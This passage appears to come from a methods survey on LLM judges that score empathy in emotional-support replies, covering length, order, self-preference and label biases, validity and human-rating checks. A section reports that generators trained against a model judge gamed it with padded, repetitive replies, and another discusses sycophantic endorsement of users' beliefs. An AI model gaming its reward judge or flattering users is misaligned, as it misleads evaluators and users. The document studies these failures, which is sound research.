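| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

The warm version scored about a point higher than the original for every model. The training conversations were the same apart from the rewriting, so the models probably learned little about supporting people beyond the tone. But warmth usually suits counselling, and the rewriting may also have changed the length of the replies. Without human ratings of these replies, it is hard to tell how much of the gain is bias. The experiment also didn't cover situations where warmth would be out of place.

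### Separating length and warmth from empathy

Showing that one has understood a person takes words, so subtracting the usual effect of length from every score will unfairly lower the scores of replies that are longer because they respond to more of the message. The effect of warmth is even harder to remove, because warmth is part of empathy under EPITOME. A better approach is to compare replies that differ in only one respect.

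*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports a test of whether model judges rank replies in the same order as people do. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a non-empathetic one of similar length and content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply. As a judge, GPT-4o matched the human order in 78% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it in 80%. An older automatic measure of warmth matched it in only 31%, so the judges were evidently responding to more than the kind of warmth it detects.

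However, the overall figures overstate the judges' reliability because they include comparisons between the empathetic reply and the short neutral one, where a judge could succeed by picking the longer text. The paper reports that both judges were less reliable when the difference in empathy was subtle.

Editing an existing reply is another way to keep its content constant. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, models edited doctors' replies to make them more empathetic, and the researchers checked that the edits preserved the medical facts. Judges found the edited replies more empathetic than the originals in over 90% of comparisons. But adding sympathy usually makes a reply longer, so researchers still have to control the length.

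For the promotion message, "I finally got promoted today at work!", a set of small edits might look like this:

| Version | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Congratulations on the promotion! Hope you have a great evening." | 10 |
| Warmer | "Congratulations on the promotion! I'm so, so happy for you!" | 10 |
| More understanding | "Congratulations on the promotion! 'Finally' sounds like a long wait." | 10 |
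| Longer | "Congratulations on the promotion! Promotions are a big step in anyone's career. Hope you have a great evening." | 18 |

A judge of empathy should score the third reply higher than the first, because the third picks up a word the speaker used. If the fourth reply also scores higher, the judge is rewarding length. Whether the second deserves a higher score depends on the rubric, and human ratings of the same four replies would help settle that question. If the warmer version gains 0.3 points from people and 1.0 from the judge, the judge overvalues warmth by 0.7 points. A researcher would need many such sets, including some about bad news and some where the person wants only information.

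### Order in pairwise comparison

A judge that chooses between two replies may favour one because of the order in which they appear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and required them to pick a winner. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

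One likely cause is that language models use some parts of a long input better than others. But the direction of the bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the later summary both times in 794 of these pairs and the earlier summary both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a more even split, 68 to 38. In *MTalk-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly favoured the first reply.

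The order in which a judge sees two replies can decide a study's result if one generator's reply always comes second. Suppose a judge picks the second reply in 40% of pairs regardless of content and splits its other choices evenly between the two positions. The generator in second place then wins 70% of comparisons against an equally good rival.

Judging every pair in both orders removes this advantage. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests personalised emotional support, runs each comparison three times in each order. Qi's rule of recording a tie when the two orders disagree is cautious, but it combines two different results. Equal ratings in both orders are evidence about the replies, while a verdict that changes with the order mostly reflects the judge's instability. Reporting these cases separately would make high tie rates easier to interpret.

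More accurate judges tend to be less affected by presentation order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on one dataset and found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the rate at which verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. Even the accurate judges flipped sometimes, so researchers still need to test both orders.

### Preference for the judge's own model

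A judge may prefer replies written by the same model, or by a related one. Simply counting how often it does so is misleading, because its own replies may be the best. Ansari and colleagues avoided this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank bias is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If they place the answer fourth and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. All eight judges had a positive bias, even though they didn't know which model had written which answer. The average was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. In the simulated consultations it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

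Win rates would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put Opus first overall. The two Qwen models lost most comparisons in their own rankings but still placed their answers higher than other judges did. Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so the study can't show whether a model or the other judges ranked its answer more accurately.

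Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) reached the opposite result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task that removed writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and repeated the exercise 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Since the models wrote no new text, a judge could not recognise its own phrasing.

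Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference, though individual judges varied a good deal.

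The two studies are compatible if judges favour their own models mainly because the wording, formatting or reasoning is familiar. Empathetic replies are full of stylistic habits, so the medical study is probably the better guide to how judges score them.

Yao and colleagues looked at self-preference in empathy scores directly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote 156 short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient their diagnosis, and each then scored both sets. Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o inflates its own affective empathy and Claude deflates its own. However, GPT-4o scored about 0.3 points higher than Claude whichever model had written the speech. A lenient judge and a strict one would produce this pattern without favouring anyone. A fairer test subtracts the general difference between the judges:

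self-preference = (GPT score − Claude score, on GPT's replies) − (GPT score − Claude score, on Claude's replies)

If both gaps are about 0.3, the result is about zero.

On the same figures, the common precaution of stopping models from scoring their own replies would give Claude a 0.3-point advantage unrelated to quality. GPT-4o's replies would get only Claude's stricter scores, while Claude's would get only GPT-4o's more generous ones. Using the same judge from a third family for both generators avoids this. Excluding only the exact model may also not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats a judge's preference for its own model family as a separate source of error.

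### Labels that say who wrote the reply

Self-preference returned in the experiment by Chae and colleagues once the judges saw labels. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored alike when it didn't know their source. They presented each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the true source made no significant difference. Six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 did only the latter.

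In a smaller test with written research proposals, the "own" label similarly raised scores for overall quality, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. This matters when a generator judges and revises its own reply, because the prompt often labels the reply as the generator's own.

Giving judges the models' names had little effect in the medical study, where the average rank bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may not recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas the label "your own" makes it clear that the judge wrote the answer.

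Labels can also change how a judge compares human writing with model writing. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, published in February 2026, gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short pieces of creative writing. It added a line such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", then swapped the labels. It measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label.

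For creative writing, moving the "human" label in this way changed the choice rate by anywhere from 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). GPT-4o's rate changed by 16 points for creative writing and 6 points for factual answers. The judges mentioned the source in at most 2% of their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found no such mentions.

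Judges acknowledged some other cues more often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's education in 76% of its explanations on factual answers but only 13% on creative writing, even though swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" shifted its choices there by 74 points. All six judges are now old, but a judge comparing replies from people and models still should not see where the replies came from. Researchers should also check for replies that reveal their source with phrases like "As an AI".

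### Sample verdicts that mostly accept

The sample ratings in a prompt can bias a judge through their balance alone. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this in November 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, which decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. Each prompt contained four sample verdicts. The researchers changed the balance of the samples and kept the answers the same:

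| Sample verdicts | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 points above the human rate. Using three rejections instead had almost no effect. On NExT-QA, the prompt with mostly acceptances led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections among 200 answers.

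Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "yes" and that the samples strengthened this tendency. But with balanced samples it accepted about as many answers as people did, so the explanation is uncertain. The researchers also tested each kind of skew with only one set of samples, and the acceptance-heavy set covered a different mix of questions. They give reasons to think that this mix did not cause the effect, including a similar, smaller effect in prompts with just one sample.

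The study used one small judge and yes-or-no verdicts, so it is unclear whether empathy scores from 1 to 5 would show the same pattern. The risk is plausible because researchers tend to illustrate a rubric with good replies. Including low, middle and high scores in the samples takes no extra work. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging results over at least four different sets of samples.

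### The patient's age, education and diagnosis

Yao and colleagues varied the patient described in the prompt and compared the empathy scores of the replies. A difference between patient groups could come from the replies, if the generator writes more coldly to some patients, or from the judges, if they score the same words differently depending on the patient. The judges' input included the original prompt, which contained the patient's details.

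| Patient detail | Difference in affective empathy scores | Did it depend on the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | About 2.8–3.0 for children and older adults, 2.1–2.6 for ages in between | Yes, significant only with GPT-4o as judge |
| Education | Lower for patients with a medical degree than for those with a high school diploma or less | No, both judges gave lower scores |
| Diagnosis | About 2.2–3.0 for Alzheimer's disease, 1.6–2.3 for chronic heart disease | No, both judges gave lower scores for heart disease |
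| Gender and region | No significant difference | No |

Both judges scored the same replies, so the age pattern comes at least partly from GPT-4o's judging, unless Claude's scores failed to reflect a real difference. The patterns for education and diagnosis more likely come from the replies, since they appear with both judges. Their agreement doesn't prove this, because both models might associate Alzheimer's disease with receiving more sympathy. Age and diagnosis also overlap, since every patient with Alzheimer's in the design is 70 or 85.

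Cognitive empathy scores stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 for every group, so close to the maximum of 3 that there was little room for a difference to appear. The similar scores may therefore reflect the limit of the scale or equal understanding in all the speeches.

Four members of the research team also rated GPT-4o's speeches, and gave lower affective empathy scores to those for African women than to those for European women. Neither judge's scores differed significantly between these groups. With ten speeches per group and a p-value of 0.029, the human result could easily be chance, but similar scores from a judge don't establish that the generator treats the groups equally.

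A researcher could separate the two explanations by swapping the patient descriptions. The judge would score each speech written for a patient with a medical degree twice, once with the true description and once with "high school diploma" substituted, and speeches written for the other group would get the reverse swap. If a speech's score stays the same under both descriptions, the gap between groups comes from the generator treating patients differently, whereas if the score changes with the description, the gap comes from the judge. Some sensitivity to the description is reasonable, since a speech full of technical terms may suit a doctor and confuse someone else.

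### Panels of several judges

Researchers often respond to these biases by averaging several judges' scores or taking the majority vote. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to people with signs of psychosis, cites earlier work in which such panels did better than single judges. A panel also reduces the effect of any one judge's peculiarities. If one of five judges ranks its own model's answers three places too high, the panel's average rank shifts by only 0.6 places.

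The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on items with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would hardly help, because the panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

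In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation among ten judges was 0.206, which made the panel worth 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Asking one model several times adds even less independent evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of at least 0.94 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.94, three votes are worth about 1.04 independent votes.

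Treating each vote as independent evidence therefore makes results look too certain. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of replies, the researcher has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. With a correlation of 0.206 between judges' votes on the same pair, this understates the variance of the average by a factor of 2.85, so the error margins should be about 1.7 times as wide.

Averaging also leaves any bias the judges share. A panel of the four MentalAlign-70k judges, for example, would still overrate empathy by about 0.7 points. Contreras found a subtler shared error, in which judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's answers to a questionnaire about itself, while human ratings of the same responses did not. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording did not account for this.

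Spending the money on one better judge may do as much good. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find biases on tasks with correct answers, and found 48 in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters but 19 in one with 14 billion. However, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model, remained highly susceptible to several kinds of bias.

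A panel of model judges is still useful for choosing which replies people should check. If three judges give a reply 2, 4 and 5 for empathy, a human rating will probably help resolve real uncertainty about its score. But checking only the replies on which the judges disagree would miss mistakes that every judge makes, so human raters also need to rate a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

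## What a high empathy score shows about the reply

A score is *valid* if it measures the quality it is named after. Agreement between judges does not establish validity, because two judges that both score politeness as empathy will agree with each other and with any human rater who does the same.

A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the reply's empathy, its politeness and random error, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. A second rater responds to the same empathy and politeness but makes different random errors. Then

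correlation between the raters = (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75

correlation of either score with empathy = √(1 / (1 + 2 + 1)) = 0.50

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports almost the same level of agreement. A Claude judge scored supportive conversations on a nine-part rubric, and four other models each gave 50 of them a single empathy score without seeing the rubric. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.748. The paper presents this as evidence that the rubric measures empathic support rather than the judge's preference for a certain style. But all the raters were language models, one of them from the judge's family, so they could all favor polished replies. The researchers left human ratings for future work.

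### Four kinds of validity

| Kind | What it requires | Example from emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The rubric covers every important part of the quality | A rubric that rewards comfort also checks whether the reply blames someone without evidence |
| Convergent validity | Scores rise and fall with other measures of the same quality | Replies with high scores make their recipients feel understood |
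| Discriminant validity | Scores don't follow measures of other qualities too closely | A fluent but cold reply gets a high score for fluency and a low one for empathy |
| Predictive validity | Scores forecast the results that the quality should bring about | People who receive high-scoring replies are less distressed a week later |

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hiding the emotion label from the generator also threatens the score's validity, because the score may then partly reflect the generator's lack of information.

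### Recipients, crowdworkers and experts

Recipients' own ratings are the most obvious check on convergent validity, and Kumar and colleagues had them for the Perceived Empathy conversations. Crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more closely than experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11.

They attribute this to recipients and crowdworkers both inflating their ratings, perhaps because generous answers seem more socially acceptable. The two groups' ratings would then be similar even if the groups judged empathy differently. Alternatively, experts may be measuring something different from recipients. An expert may mark down a clumsy reply that breaks the rules of good support, while the recipient notices that someone tried to help and feels cared for.

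The formula for weighted kappa helps to compare these explanations. With squared differences, it can be rewritten as

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

If two groups both give high ratings but their ratings of individual replies are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and so is kappa. High ratings alone therefore can't produce the crowdworkers' kappa of 0.33, but a difference in average rating could explain the experts' low kappa. Suppose that crowdworkers' and experts' ratings each correlate at 0.33 with recipients' ratings, and that all three groups have a standard deviation of 1. Crowdworkers with the same average as recipients get a kappa of 0.33. Experts whose average is two points lower get 0.66 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.11, even though the correlation is the same.

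These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers should also report ordinary correlations, which ignore differences in averages. If the crowdworkers' lead disappeared on that measure, the experts would only be stricter. If it remained, the experts would probably be judging a different quality, unless recipients and crowdworkers share a more specific bias, such as scoring long replies higher.

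Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI than when they attribute a comparable reply to a person. A judge that sees only the text can't predict this difference.

In 695 conversations collected for *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers took their own questions and problems to one of four chatbots and rated its replies on seven aspects of empathy. GPT-4o estimated the users' average ratings for 672 of these conversations. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings and matched the rounded rating 48.7% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have matched it 46.7% of the time.

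The participants' comments suggest why the task was hard. One participant, worried about several projects, called the chatbot's list of seven suggestions overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three simpler ones. A judge might well reward the apology, but the participant rated the reply "poor" and found its empathy superficial. Participants also considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the chatbots' turns, but a judge that must score every reply will also score the rest.

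Averaging a judge's scores over a conversation may also miss what matters to the recipient. Conversations with at least one poor turn got overall ratings about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. If one reply in ten falls from 4 to 2, the average falls by only 0.2. People seem to remember a bad reply, though some of the lower-rated conversations probably had other faults too.

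### Separate scores that move together

Discriminant validity is a problem within rubrics too, since several questions may produce nearly the same scores. Researchers can measure this overlap with the *variance inflation factor*:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here, R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions' scores can predict, so a factor above 10 means they predict more than 90%. Kumar and colleagues found factors above 10 in experts' ratings for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions and eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. One of the EmpatheticDialogues questions is about fluency, which should have little to do with empathy. Leaving the constant term out of the regression can inflate these factors, so anyone repeating the check should include it.

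The recipients in *SENSE-7* answered in much the same way. Their overall ratings of the seven aspects had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. For k questions with an average correlation of r, this measure is approximately

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With seven questions, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between questions. Suh and colleagues therefore averaged the seven ratings into one score. But in 195 of the 2,324 turns where all seven aspects applied, users rated at least one aspect good and another poor. The average hides these turns, which a developer looking for faults would want to read.

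Scores for warmth and understanding may overlap because someone who understands a problem often responds warmly to it. The overlap may also come from a *halo effect*, in which raters form one general impression and repeat it for every question. Small edits to a reply can help distinguish these explanations. If making the reply warmer without adding any understanding also raises its understanding score, the rater is showing a halo effect.

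### Comforting someone and agreeing with them

Ratings don't have to overlap so much. *What Users Cannot See* uses a rubric that asks about specific behaviours in a reply, and some of these are almost unrelated to comfort. The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine dimensions, which a factor analysis of 8,930 replies sorted into three groups:

| Group | Dimension | What the reply does |
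|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the person's feelings as understandable |
| | Regulatory containment | Helps calm intense feelings |
| | Esteem support | Affirms the person's worth or ability |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation |
| | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction in general psychological terms |
| | Moral discordance | Disagrees with the person's view of who is to blame |
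| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the person's view of who is to blame |
| | Appraisal endorsement | States the person's guesses about motives or the future as fact |
| | Emotional amplification | Makes the emotion more intense |

For each dimension, the judge first decides whether the behaviour is present and then rates its strength from 1 to 4. This separates failures to detect a behaviour from disagreements about its strength.

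Suppose someone writes, "My closest colleague didn't congratulate me on my promotion. He's obviously jealous." One reply might be, "That sounds hurtful. You must have hoped he'd be pleased for you." Another might be, "That sounds hurtful. He's clearly jealous, and he'll never be happy for you." Both offer comfort, but the second states a guess as fact and adds a pessimistic prediction. The writer may prefer it because it supports what they already believe. If the colleague hadn't heard the news, the second reply could damage the friendship.

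Giving the judge an emotion label wouldn't help here, because "hurt" fits both replies. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been bullied may need to hear that the bullying was wrong. The judge has to consider whether the message supports the belief, which an ordinary question about empathy doesn't cover.

The correlation between the Endorse and Soothe factors was only 0.04, so a high score for comfort reveals almost nothing about endorsement. The replies came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered 2,991 Reddit posts three times each: without a persona, as a close friend and as a therapist. About half the posts vented and half asked for advice. Compared with replies without a persona, the scores changed by these numbers of standard deviations:

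| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more comforting, but the friend agreed more with the writer's view of motives and blame, while the therapist questioned the writer's interpretation more. Emotional amplification didn't differ reliably between the personas, so a judge that checks only for heated language would miss the friend's increased agreement.

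Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies without knowing the persona. Another 94 US adults without this training rated 90 replies, including those 60. Agreement varied with both the raters and the behaviour:

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
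| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The last row gives intraclass correlations and the others give weighted kappas. On Endorse, the judges agreed with each other more than with the experts, and the experts agreed with each other least. The judges may make the same mistakes, or their ratings may be less noisy than the experts'. The experts' kappa of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so it is too uncertain to show which explanation is right. The researchers also selected replies to cover a wide range of Qwen's Endorse scores, which tends to raise agreement.

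Lay raters often missed endorsement. A majority detected it in 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both experts had marked, compared with 86% for Soothe. They also rated the three personas as about equally helpful, with scores from 2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The paper concludes that preference ratings have a blind spot. The detection result supports this, though the sample is small. The helpfulness result is weaker evidence because the friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse. Comparing the helpfulness ratings of replies with and without endorsement would be a better test. Lay raters can also detect endorsement to some extent. Their average rating agreed with the experts' average about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, so much of their difficulty may be noise in individual ratings.

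### A template that people like

A reply can also score highly by following a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. The researchers broke down each reply by ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and looked for common sequences.

They found a template that begins with paraphrasing and validation, sometimes after a phrase such as "I'm so sorry." It continues with advice, information and more paraphrasing, then alternates between encouragement and further advice. The table shows how many replies matched it:

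| Sample | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Main: replies to 101 Reddit posts | GPT-4 Turbo 83%, Llama 3.1 85%, Qwen2.5 90% | Writers with psychology or related degrees 40% |
| Second: replies to 1,000 Reddit posts | GPT-4o 69%, Llama 3.3 83%, Qwen3 60% | Top-voted Reddit comments 6% |

In the model replies that matched the template, it covered 81–92% of the sequence of tactics. Human raters in the main sample gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for replies by human writers.

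The template is fairly loose, since it allows several tactics at most points and lets them repeat. It also has no place for self-disclosure, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments and in none of the main sample's model replies. A comment that starts with a personal story can't match, so part of the difference exists because the model replies don't include such stories. The researchers also designed the template to fit the main sample, so the lower figures from the second sample are a fairer estimate.

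The study also does not show that the template causes the high ratings. The main sample could provide some evidence, because 40% of the human replies matched the template and 60% did not. If the matching replies were rated higher after controlling for length and writer, the template would be a more convincing explanation.

A familiar form may not be a flaw for someone who reads one reply on a bad day. Condolence letters also use conventional phrases, and recipients are often grateful for them. Formulaic replies become a problem when someone reads many of them or when the formula doesn't suit the situation. Only 1–11% of replies in the main sample included questions. When a message is ambiguous, such as "My sister moves to Tokyo tomorrow", a reply that paraphrases and validates without first asking how the person feels may assume the wrong feeling.

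Constant validation can also turn into *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. The researchers suggest that the template may help explain this, because a model that responds the same way to every situation will sometimes affirm a belief it should question. Researchers could test for this by giving the generator very different messages, including some that call for disagreement, and checking whether its tactics change.

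### Training a generator to raise its score

A weakness in the judge matters more when replies are chosen by their scores. If the three parts of the model at the start of this section are normally distributed, with variances of 1 for empathy, 2 for politeness and 1 for error, a reply that scores one point above average is expected to be only 0.25 points above average in empathy, but 0.5 in politeness. Training the generator on these scores can make this worse, because it may learn ways of raising the score that were absent from its original replies.

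In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small Qwen judge raised their scores by writing overly long replies, repeating recent messages, asking unnecessary questions and repeatedly reaffirming details of the conversation. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other ways to exploit the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit, but the researchers didn't use it for training because of its cost and usage limits.

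A higher score may also make no difference to readers. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* measures four features of replies from five models. Three of the features were already near the top of the scale, so the researchers trained for the fourth, which was explicitly acknowledging and mirroring feelings. The combined score rose, but human raters showed no reliable preference for the new replies.

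Researchers have tried several ways to make the reward harder to exploit:

- *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe exploitation with a reward model that returned a numerical score. Comparing replies with a reference answer and giving only pass-or-fail rewards both made training more robust.
- *PERM* (2026) argues that rewarding only the reply's qualities produces generic empathy, while rewarding only the user's needs produces useful but cold advice. Its reward considers both.
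- *RLVER* (2025) uses the emotion score of a simulated user. This makes the reward depend on how a conversation develops, but a language model still produces the score, so the generator could learn to please the simulation.
- *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the rubric from turn to turn. Scores improved on three tests under three model judges. The paper warns that such a reward may make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

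*LLUMI* (2026) describes a writing assistant for mental health support that learned from feedback in online communities. Human raters judged its replies on readability, empathy, connection, practical guidance and safety, and the researchers used these ratings in a second round of training. The researchers conclude that the training substantially improved how supportive the replies seemed to people. The human feedback probably helped, though the study doesn't compare it with training on a model judge's scores.

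### Whether people are better off afterwards

Even a higher empathy rating from people doesn't establish that a reply will lead to better outcomes. In *SENSE-7*, users' empathy ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66 with task success, engagement, a positive experience and willingness to use the chatbot again. But the same people answered all these questions at the end of the conversation, so a good general impression could have raised every answer.

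The most direct test of a judge's scores is in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, by Li, Liang and colleagues (2026). They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach for physical activity that differed mainly in empathy. Thirty-three people began the six-week study, and 13 provided enough data for the main analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 conversations with the EPITOME questions and gave the non-empathetic version clearly lower scores on all three questions. However, the participants' own empathy ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

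The judge's scores weakly predicted what users reported after each conversation. Scores for emotional reactions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with how useful people found the coach, 0.16 with their intention to follow its advice and 0.14 with their confidence in their own ability. Many conversations came from the same people, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each came from a different person.

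Average step counts didn't differ significantly between the non-empathetic version (4,741), the standard one (5,217) and the most empathetic one (4,885). Intention and confidence changed more favourably over time with the most empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may help people who don't consciously notice it. That is possible, but they tested many outcomes on a small group, and the p-values for these two trends, 0.031 and 0.047, were not far below the usual 0.05 threshold.

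The evidence that chatbots can reduce distress is stronger than the evidence that empathy scores predict such a reduction. *What Users Cannot See* cites a two-week randomised trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017), in which the therapy chatbot Woebot reduced self-reported symptoms of depression. A trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggests that a newer chatbot can also reduce symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders. These trials tested complete treatments, so they can't show whether replies with higher empathy scores helped more.

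A direct test would randomly assign people to receive replies with high or low judge scores, keep the length and advice similar, and measure their distress immediately and again later. It should also measure their beliefs and behaviour, because people may enjoy conversations that are bad for them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites work by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots, even though talking to them made their attitudes more extreme and more certain.

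## Testing a judge on human ratings and correcting its averages

Published agreement figures describe other judges, rubrics and replies, so a researcher who wants to rely on a judge's scores needs human ratings from their own study. A few hundred ratings can show whether the judge could replace a human rater and how far its average score is from the human average.

### Collecting the human ratings

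Suppose a researcher is comparing two generators on EmpatheticDialogues. The steps, in order, are:

1. Draw messages at random within each of the 32 emotions, and take both generators' replies to every message. Two hundred messages give about six per emotion. If the sample's mix of emotions differs from the full test set's, weight the results to match.
2. Have at least three people rate each reply independently, without knowing the judge's score or which generator wrote it.
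3. Split the messages at random into two parts before looking at any ratings. Write and adjust the judge's prompt on one part, then fix the prompt and the model version and test them on the other.
4. On the test part, calculate the judge's error separately for each generator.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) explains that the corrections described below assume the rated replies are a random sample. Replies picked because several judges disagreed about them are harder than average and would distort the estimate. Rewording the judge's prompt after looking at even a few disagreements makes those replies unsuitable for testing, because the judge then fits them better than the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated replies per generator and reports no corrected statistics below 15.

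Measuring how much people disagree requires several ratings per reply, but collecting them is an inefficient way to estimate an average. With 600 ratings in total, rating 600 replies once each gives a more precise mean than rating 200 replies three times each. A reasonable compromise is to collect three ratings each for about 100 replies and one for each of the others.

The researcher must also decide whether to show raters the emotion label. Raters who see it will tend to agree with a judge that has it, even about faults that the generator could not have avoided. If the score is meant to describe how a reply seems to someone reading the conversation, the raters should see only the conversation, even if the judge also sees the label.

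### Could the judge replace a rater?

Agreement statistics have no built-in threshold for accepting a judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one based on how well people do the same task. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

Say three people give a reply 3, 4 and 4 for empathy, and the judge gives it a 4. The judge matches the last two raters exactly, so it beats the first. When the second rater is left out, the judge and that rater have given the same score, which counts as a success for both. Over all replies, this produces two shares for each rater:

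- *a*, the share of replies on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the rater is
- *b*, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge

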